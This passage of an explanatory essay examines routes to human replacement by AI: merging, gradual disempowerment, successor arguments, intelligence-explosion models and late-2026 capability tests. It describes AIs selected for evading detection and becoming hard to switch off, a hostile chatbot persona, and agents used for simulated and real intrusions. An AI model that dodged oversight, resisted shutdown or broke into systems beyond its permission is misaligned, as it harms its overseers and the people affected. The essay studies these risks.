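If the machine is 1,000 times faster than the brain and the brain does 10% of the work, the combined mind is only about ten times faster than a person. If the brain does 1%, the combined mind is about 91 times faster. A rival machine without a human part would run 1,000 times faster. Anyone competing with such machines would have a strong reason to keep reducing the brain's share of the work until it contributed almost nothing.

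Chess offers a small precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs managed their machines better. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner rarely finds a better move than the program does.

A faster connection might not help either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. They predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at around 10 bits a second, so he might as well use a telephone. The best Neuralink users are close to this rate, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because they are doing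 the same tasks as people with a mouse. An implant that read many parts of the brain at once might collect information that people cannot put into words or movements, but nobody has shown that it would.

Defenders of merging can answer that the human part should set the goals and leave the speed to the machine. A company's owner doesn't have to type as fast as the staff, and a few good decisions a day might be enough. This is the best reply to the objection that humans are too slow, but it concedes that people would still need to control AI after merging with it. Employees follow instructions because they understand them and have reasons to obey, and an electrode cannot give a machine that understanding or those reasons. A person would have the same problem directing an untrustworthy superintelligence through an implant as through a keyboard. The implant might be worse, because if it could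 write to the brain, the machine could change what the person wants.

### Would a gradually replaced person survive?

If the biological part is the bottleneck, the obvious solution is to replace it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer piece by piece, checking each time that the patient feels no difference. Kurzweil thinks people could survive such a process. He argues that the matter in our cells is constantly replaced, and that we remain ourselves because its pattern persists.

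The philosopher Susan Schneider disputes this in *Artificial You* (2019). If a person is just a pattern, a perfect copy in a computer is that person too, even while the original is still alive. Yet most people in the original's position would not agree to die because a copy existed. A defender of the pattern theory can add that a person must also exist continuously through space and time, which rules out the copy. But Schneider points out that enhancement changes the pattern. Somebody who gains a vastly better memory, new senses and different interests may have a pattern so unlike the old one that, by this theory, the earlier person no longer exists, though the theory sets no threshold for this.

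Replacing the brain slowly does not settle whether the patient survives. If the surgeon kept every cell removed and later reassembled them into a working brain, there would be two brains, one made of new parts and one of the old. The second seems to have at least as good a claim to be the patient. If so, going slowly only hid the loss from the patient while it was happening.

Another doubt is whether a computer chip can support conscious experience, which Schneider thinks is still unknown. If it can't, someone who replaced enough of their brain with chips would stop feeling anything, though the resulting machine would still talk like them.

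The philosopher David Chalmers argues that conscious experience would survive if a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, so they would go on saying that they see bright red. If their experience disappeared, it would have to vanish suddenly with a single neuron, or fade while they sincerely insisted that nothing was wrong. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe.

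His argument is persuasive for a replacement that works exactly like the original, but merging requires one that works much better. It also concerns whether somebody would be conscious, not whether they would be the same person. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that in cases like this there may be no fact about whether the person survives, and that survival matters less than we think, as long as enough memory and character continue. People who accept his view have less to fear from gradual replacement. Those who don't would be taking an irreversible risk, and no known test would show afterwards whether the person had survived, because the machine would remember being the patient either way.

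### Which kind of extinction would it be?

Torres has tried to clarify these disputes by distinguishing kinds of human extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines terminal, final and normative extinction. A comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* describes a fourth kind, phyletic extinction, which Torres also discusses elsewhere.

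| Kind | What happens | Would hybridisation be this? |
|---|---|---|
| Phyletic | *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species | Only if the changes were large enough |
| Terminal | *Homo sapiens* disappears forever | Only if the mixed descendants were a new species |
| Final | *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors | No |
| Normative | Successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness | Only if the mixing cost them that |

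Hybridisation comes closest to phyletic extinction, in which a species ends by changing into another. The worked example isn't even phyletic extinction, because people with 1% altered ancestry could still have children with anybody alive today. If the descendants did become a new species, that would also be terminal extinction under Torres's 2023 definition, but not under the definition in the Daily Nous comment, which requires that humanity have no successors. Replacing every brain with a machine might be normative extinction, if Schneider's doubts about chips are justified.

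*Extinct and Alive* asks whether a kind of organism can go extinct while its members are still alive, since new technologies can alter a species without killing any individuals. The question is reasonable, because conservationists regret the loss of a distinct wild population even when its hybrid descendants thrive. They usually value the population's rarity, its history or its place in an ecosystem. The equivalent is less obvious for 8 billion people whose family trees have been mixing for as long as humans have existed.

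Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly to include any successors. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that if the word means only the biological species, transhumanists who would let *Homo sapiens* die out favour extinction, whatever they call themselves. The paper *'Humanity'* finds no clear agreement among philosophers on which meaning is right.

Even if the species has ended, it is a further question whether anything bad happened. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the resulting condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, for example because future people never get to live. The Victorian philosopher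 Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest of conceivable crimes if everyone freely chose to have no children, even though this would kill nobody.

Sidgwick's objection doesn't apply to hybridisation, because people go on having children. Torres holds the equivalence view, which implies that a slow and voluntary hybridisation would not be bad. Torres opposes merging mainly because a few powerful people would impose it on everybody else and abandon those who refused. That is a strong objection to coercion, but it would apply equally to a compulsory implant that left the species intact. Someone who objects even to voluntary mixing has to explain what the descendants would lack, which is hard to do in the worked example, where they would owe 99% of their ancestry to unaltered people.

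## Could machines replace people without a war?

Competition with machines might leave humanity with no descendants, even without a war, whereas hybridisation would at least leave some. A firm whose machines work faster and more cheaply than people can undercut one that employs people, and a government or army that relies on machines may outdo one that doesn't. Each decision to hand over a job can be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions could leave people with no part in running the world and eventually without the means to survive.

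### From robot heirs to natural selection

Moravec described this kind of replacement in *Mind Children*. Once robots could build and improve themselves, he wrote, they would carry on human culture without people, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He expected the early stages to be pleasant. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed taxing companies to pay pensions to workers displaced by automation, and lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth. Later, he thought, people might live like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets, according to The Futurist (1999). *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) contrasted Moravec, who thought that AIs in space would leave the Earth alone for some time, with de Garis, who expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them.

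*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power would make robots with a reptile's senses and movement possible within the decade, but no robot in 2000 came close. Moravec's argument about competition doesn't depend on his timetable, however.

In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined people who had copied their minds into computers and could hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. Those who handed over the most might work most efficiently and make the most copies of themselves. Competition could then eliminate play, friendship and even consciousness, because they would use up resources and earn nothing. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power above all others in the world, could reliably control such competition. However, a bad singleton would have no rival to correct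 it.

The economist Robin Hanson described a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016), but was much more optimistic about it. An em, short for emulation, is a copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. Firms would make many copies of a few hundred of the most productive people, and wages would fall to roughly the cost of running a copy. Ordinary humans could not compete for work, but they could live on investments. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month, which would turn a $1,000 investment into about $4 million in a year. People who owned nothing would depend on charity, and everybody else would be comfortable only as long as the ems respected their property.

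*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. The argument doesn't depend on copying a human brain, which nobody can do yet.

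Hendrycks expects this selection to favour bad behaviour. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Companies are also less likely to switch off a system if their daily work depends on it, which gives an advantage to systems that make themselves hard to remove. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The definition is broad enough that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

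The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AI. Hendrycks's partial answer is that customers can select only for what they notice, so an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Selection could therefore make AI tamer as long as people choose which systems to copy and can detect bad behaviour. The comparison with dogs no longer holds if AI systems choose their own successors, and Boudry and Friederich agree that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

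### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. It credits voting and consumer choice in part, but gives more weight to the fact that these systems can't function without human work and thought, and so can't neglect people completely. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The paper assumes neither selfish machines nor an AI that seizes power.

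About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have a reason to provide what people want because people earn money by being useful and then spend it. If machines do the work, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to provide what they want. Firms would have strong incentives to replace workers with machines. They can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power, while a person takes years to train, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for a machine. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer will learn it, which makes the machines more necessary. Wages might rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do everything, as they do in a model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

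Culture has depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can now write, recommend and converse, so harmful ideas may no longer need healthy human communities to spread. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and these accounts became training data for later models. Users could then get similar behaviour from another company's model with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and still needed people to publicise it, so it is only a weak precedent for a culture that machines sustain by themselves.

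Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army and police, which limits what even a dictator can do. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd defending the parliament building. A government with automated weapons and police would not face such refusals. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Citizens might struggle even to challenge the government in court if AI had drafted laws too complex for them to understand.

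The three systems may fail to correct one another. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but the industry can also influence the government, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their money to sway politicians and public attitudes. Protecting people in one area may also leave them more exposed in another. If the state gives everybody an income after machines take their jobs, people lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it. If it then regulates AI-made content to protect them from manipulation, it also gains power over what they believe. Meanwhile, companies seeking profits, states trying to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people wanting companions all have reasons to use more AI.

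Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may remain prosperous but have less and less influence over the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, which could end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. Depending on a machine is therefore not enough to make people permanently disempowered. Nearly everyone depends on electricity, for example, but voters can still replace the government that regulates the power companies.

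### How people could fall behind in a growing economy

Suppose that machines now produce 1% of everything and that their output grows by 20% a year, while human output grows by 2%. After t years, the ratio of machine output to human output is

(1/99) × (1.20/1.02)^t.

The ratio reaches 1 after about 28 years, when machines produce half of the total. By then human output has risen by about 74%.

| Years from now | Machines' share of output | Human output, if today's is 100 |
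|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 5% | 122 |
| 20 | 21% | 149 |
| 30 | 57% | 181 |
| 40 | 87% | 221 |
| 50 | 97% | 269 |

The change is hard to see for the first decade and fast after that. Machines take 28 years to produce half of all output, but only another 14 or so to produce nine tenths. If their output grew by 10% a year, they would take about 61 years to reach half. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow growth, and it would often be hard to say how much of a product was the machine's work.

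People can produce a small share of the world's output and still be rich, as the Swiss do with less than 1%. But people lose their livelihoods if their incomes don't keep up with the price of what they need. Food and housing require land and energy, which the owners of machines would want too. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, warned that this competition could make necessities unaffordable. If a family spends 30% of its income on food and housing, and its income grows by 2% a year while those prices rise by 10% a year, the same food and housing will take its entire income after 16 years. A family that owned farmland would gain from the same rise in prices, so the effect on a family depends on what it owns.

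### What ownership, law and voting could prevent

Moravec's pensions would be easy to afford in the worked example. After 30 years, a 10% tax on machine output, paid out to people, would be worth 13% of everything they produced themselves, rising to 67% after 40 years. People would have difficulty keeping enough power to collect the tax.

Owning shares in the machines would bring people income, but perhaps not lasting power. Beren Millidge points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, however, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they will lose their livelihoods.

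The law could require companies run by AI systems to have human owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes such companies and responds to the objection that they would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that AI will become more important to the economy in any case, and that a human owner has a reason to stop an AI from spending the company's money on its own aims. This works only if the owner understands the business well enough to notice such spending. The paper concedes that other kinds of disempowerment will require political remedies.

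Voting could do a good deal to protect people whose work is no longer needed. Retired people produce little for the market, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But those governments still depend on workers, who have their own reasons to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No electorate has ever had to control a state that needed none of its citizens' work.

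The closest precedents are rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or other resources rather than taxes on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which recommends a tax on AI use, claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little political power. Rentier states are therefore much stronger evidence that people will lose power than that they will lose their livelihoods. Norway kept both its democracy and its oil wealth, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil, though it also still needs its citizens' taxes and work. Its success supports the paper's advice to introduce AI taxes early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens.

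### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual disempowerment is implausible because people would fight back. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would restrain it. His examples of resistance include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI.

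Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect countries that limit AI to fall behind those that don't, and they think governments with advanced AI could stop unrest before it became effective. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, since the British government defeated them by sending thousands of soldiers and making machine-breaking punishable by death. Organised workers have sometimes done better. In 2023 American screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI after a 148-day strike. Jedlička argues convincingly that people would notice and object, but he does less to show that they could resist competition from countries that kept developing AI.

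It is also hard to tell whether disempowerment is happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had ceded their authority, and that disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military AI. The prediction will also be hard to disprove until researchers agree on a measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, or the share of popular culture that it produces.

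### What the evidence on work and delegation can show

Studies have found different effects of AI on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations. Both findings could be right, since beginners may lose opportunities while the average worker is barely affected.

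Neither study measures whether people are losing control. A programmer who loses a job can still vote and may find other work. Employment statistics also won't show the loss of influence when a manager keeps a job but approves whatever the AI recommends.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that in 77% of business use through its programming interface, the customer delegated a task to the AI instead of working through it with the AI. Delegating a task is still very different from letting AI decide what a company should do. In the same month, Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public contracts. Human politicians gave it the title and could take it away, so the appointment is weak evidence that the state had lost control.

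*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks more directly at influence over individuals. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' view of reality, or lead them to judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risk in a typical conversation is therefore low, but there could still be many cases among millions of users.

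They also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI working alone. If the assistants change their human partners' values, and these teams outperform unassisted people, human values could lose influence even while people still hold every job.

### The case for welcoming successors

Some people would be glad to see machines take over. Moravec regarded them as humanity's children, and good parents do not usually mind when their children surpass them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks this succession is inevitable. He argues that no authority can make all of humanity act together, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He wants people to prepare for this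 and take pride in it.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, is more selective. He would hand the future only to a "worthy successor", which would have to be conscious and able to keep discovering new forms of value.

The philosopher Derek Shiller's paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a moral argument for replacing humanity that doesn't depend on replacement being inevitable. Shiller starts from the idea that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if the cost to themselves is fairly small. He thinks it plausible that people will soon be able to create artificial beings with any physical and psychological traits they choose, including beings with better lives than humans have. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that these beings can use the planet's resources.

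Such an extinction could happen without anyone being killed, if people stopped having children. In Torres's terms it would be terminal but not final, because humanity would leave successors. Shiller's argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who already believes in making sacrifices for future generations, because they would need a reason to care about strangers born in 300 years but exclude those who aren't human.

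### Replies to the case for replacement

Even if Sutton's prediction is correct, that doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome it. Hendrycks accuses people with such views of confusing evolution with progress. He adds that even those who want to fill the universe with digital minds would lose very little by going slowly, perhaps a few galaxies a year, while a hasty mistake could ruin the entire future.

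Replacement might also sacrifice the interests of people alive today. Children normally take over as their parents grow old, and often look after them, but machines might take over while billions of people still had work they cared about and children to raise. Shiller's "comparatively small cost" therefore depends on replacement being much gentler than competition would probably make it. Even if everyone kept a comfortable income, that wouldn't compensate people who had wanted grandchildren.

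Very few people have agreed to be replaced by machines. A couple may decide not to have children, but no couple, company or government has the right to make that choice for everybody else. Parents don't ask their children's permission before having them either, but having children doesn't require everyone else to die out. A defender of replacement could agree to wait until everyone consents. That would make the proposal harmless, but replacement would then almost certainly never happen.

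Attachment to humanity may in itself be a good reason to want it to continue. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Few parents would exchange their child for a happier and more talented one. Critics can object that racists also appeal to attachment to their own kind. But wanting humanity to continue doesn't require denying rights to anyone else, and is compatible with creating artificial minds that live alongside people.

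In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after our own. This is a reason to have artificial descendants as well as biological ones, not instead of them. Shiller could answer that both would need the same limited resources. His case for complete extinction is therefore stronger if the successors have to stay on Earth than if they can live in space, as Moravec expected.

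The successors might also have no experiences. Bostrom compared a technologically advanced civilisation without consciousness to a "Disneyland with no children". Suppose an artificial life would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machine were conscious, and nothing if it weren't. Someone who cared only about expected value would favour replacement if the chance of consciousness were above 10%. If the artificial life were worth a thousand times as much, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. Few people would end humanity at those odds, particularly since nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness and a mistake might leave no one able to experience anything.

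Even someone who accepts Shiller's argument has little reason to welcome replacement through competition. He imagines people carefully choosing their successors' traits, but competition favours whatever spreads best. Hendrycks points out that this could be bad for the machines too, because it might trap them in endless conflict with one another. People who want a worthy successor would therefore have to keep control of AI long enough to choose one.

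## Could a superintelligence gain godlike power?

Machines could gradually replace people even if no single machine were especially powerful. A hostile superintelligence, however, would endanger humanity only if people couldn't stop it. Writers often call the power it would need godlike, but that word is too broad. A machine might be able to kill a billion people but not everyone, and even killing everyone would require far less than omnipotence.

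### De Garis's calculation

The boldest estimate of a machine's power is the comparison between an asteroid-sized artilect and a human brain that de Garis revised in his 2008 paper. His figure for the brain rests on about 10^11 nerve cells, each with about 10^4 connections that carry at most 10 bits a second. This gives

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits a second.

He expected engineers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and to switch it in a femtosecond, which is a millionth of a billionth of a second. A hand-held machine would then perform 10^40 switches a second, and an asteroid-sized one would perform 10^52. In 2001 he had put the figure for the larger machine at 10^55. The larger machine would be 10^36 times faster than the brain.

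Ordinary hardware is far from this. In 2017 researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom, but they had to cool it to a few degrees above absolute zero and read it with a special microscope. Heat is a more basic obstacle. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit always releases heat, at least 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If every switch erased a bit, the asteroid-sized machine would give off 3 × 10^31 watts, about 75,000 times the output of the Sun.

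De Garis knew that ordinary circuits this dense would explode, so he proposed reversible computing, which never erases information and which he claimed generates no heat. In theory the heat can approach zero, but only if the machine runs slowly, and he wanted it to run extremely fast. Quantum mechanics requires about one electronvolt, comparable to the energy of a chemical bond, for a switch that takes a femtosecond. If a millionth of that energy turned into heat at each switch, the hand-held machine would give off about 80 times as much power as all of humanity uses.

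Size is another problem. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cross a machine a kilometre wide, and each atom would switch over 3 billion times in that time, so distant parts of the machine could not work closely together at that speed.

De Garis also expected artilects to be quantum computers, able to "compute" 2^N things at once with N quantum bits. But measuring such a computer gives only one result, and researchers have found very large speed-ups only for particular problems, such as factoring big numbers.

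### Why more operations don't bring unlimited power

Even if someone built the machine, its speed wouldn't show how intelligent it was. De Garis conceded that the supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched his figure for the brain but were "far from being intelligent". Since 2022 the fastest supercomputers have performed more than 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, a hundred times his figure. They still can't hold a conversation without suitable software.

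How much extra computing helps depends on the problem. Suppose a game offers 30 possible moves at each turn, and a program examines every possible sequence. With 10^36 times as much computing, it could look only about 24 moves further ahead, because 30^24 is close to 10^36. Good programs do far better because they use a better method, which ignores most sequences.

Predicting the future can be even harder. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a machine that measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more days of useful prediction, and it can't obtain those measurements just by thinking.

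Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even a perfect reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would have to do experiments, and it could lose to an opponent that started with a large enough advantage. The best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns. Ord adds that the solar system has only one star to supply energy, and that expansion to others would be slow. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each impose a tighter limit.

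Manufacturing and testing also take time. A better chip design is of little use until somebody makes the chips, and a new chip factory usually takes years to build. A superintelligence could plan the work better and run many experiments at once, but testing whether a drug prevents disease for five years would still take five years.

These limits rule out omnipotence, but they offer little reassurance because they are probably far above human ability. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Humans came to dominate other animals while still far from the limits of physics.

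### How an intelligence explosion would work

In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that this feedback loop can include human researchers and automated tests, so it doesn't require a program to rewrite itself.

Two forces work against each other. Better AI can do more research, but new ideas also become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of the total research input so far produces r doublings of AI ability, and that this ability supplies all further input. Each doubling of input then takes

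2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. At an r of 1.2 it takes 13% less time, and at 0.7 it takes 23% more. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Ability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years | 128 |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096 |

Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, but slows if r is below 1 unless people add researchers or computing power from outside the loop.

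"Ability" in such models usually means efficiency, so an increase lets the same chips run more AI researchers or run them faster. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the supply of labour, which is easier to model than intelligence. A million tireless researchers of ordinary talent would be very powerful, but they might only have ideas that humans could also have.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

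In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, gave a median estimate of 1.2 for r. Their range, from 0.4 to 3.6, allows for both an explosion and a fizzle.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a value of 1 by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI developers have needed about a third as much computing as the year before to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency has therefore roughly tripled annually, and research input has grown at about the same rate. Two of the economists work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), they say they want to know whether to expect progress to accelerate.

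But r alone can't answer that question, because AI doesn't yet supply all the research input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also ask how much more research gets done when AI improves. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their figures, the strength of the whole loop is

r × 6.5 × g,

where g is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points by which the index rises for a given proportional gain in efficiency, so a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1. With r at 1, g must therefore be above about 15%.

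The best evidence on g is weak. Staff at Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025, when AI had not been shown to help programmers much, and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain spread over those 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. At that strength, if the outside inputs stopped growing, each doubling of research input would take about a third longer than the last.

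The result depends heavily on which estimates go into the formula. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho, that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of training counts. They also think the fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, and METR's own survey of technical workers found between 1.4 and 2. Using their method with these alternatives gives the following:

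| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in staff productivity | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds 1 only when the two highest figures are combined, so there is no good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. But the figures are averages over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each further point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

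Even fully automated research might run short of chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. This would help, but some algorithms show their advantage only in very large models, and training those would still require more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, but shortages of power or money, or local opposition to data centres, could slow that growth.

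AI might also improve only part of what matters. Suppose training has two equal costs, and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that cost, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. AI could then become superhuman at these while remaining mediocre at running a laboratory or judging which research is worth doing.

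### The dispute over runaway growth

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis's defenders assume far more growth than they have shown to be likely. He particularly criticises Bostrom's suggestion that machine intelligence might have been doubling every 18 months. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, he responds that fifty years of exponential growth in hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet also expects diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

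Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold every eight years. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence, which is a problem for both Bostrom's doubling time and Thorstad's reply to it.

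Thorstad is right that the defenders have to justify their growth assumptions. But even with diminishing returns, progress may still speed up if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

Ord's own objection concerns the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In many economic models, an r above 1 leads to infinite ability within a finite time. In the first table above, an r of 1.2 would do so after 7.7 years. But AI improves in steps, and Ord proves that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

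He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Since they run on those computers, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If no step can take less than a month, their speed never becomes infinite, but after just under four years it would be doubling every month, which is more than a 4,000-fold increase each year.

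Ord expects there to be such a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but developers take months to train a better model, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades. He thinks an explosion would probably speed up for a while, settle into fast exponential growth, and then level off. In his view, even research running ten times faster would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

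His mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues. Growth over a short range can't show what will happen later, so a loop strength below 1 today doesn't rule out an explosion, nor would a later rise above 1 prove that AI will become vastly superhuman.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

METR's most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests don't include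 long enough tasks.

As Ord explains, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of work in the tests, mostly routine professional tasks on a computer. That would not make it infinitely intelligent, and it might still be unable to keep learning from experience or to have original ideas.

AI's cyber ability has grown quickly too. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated supply-chain attack. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. The model completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Because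 the tests used simulated targets and no safeguards, they don't measure how often the public version would succeed against a well-defended company. But real networks are vulnerable too, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

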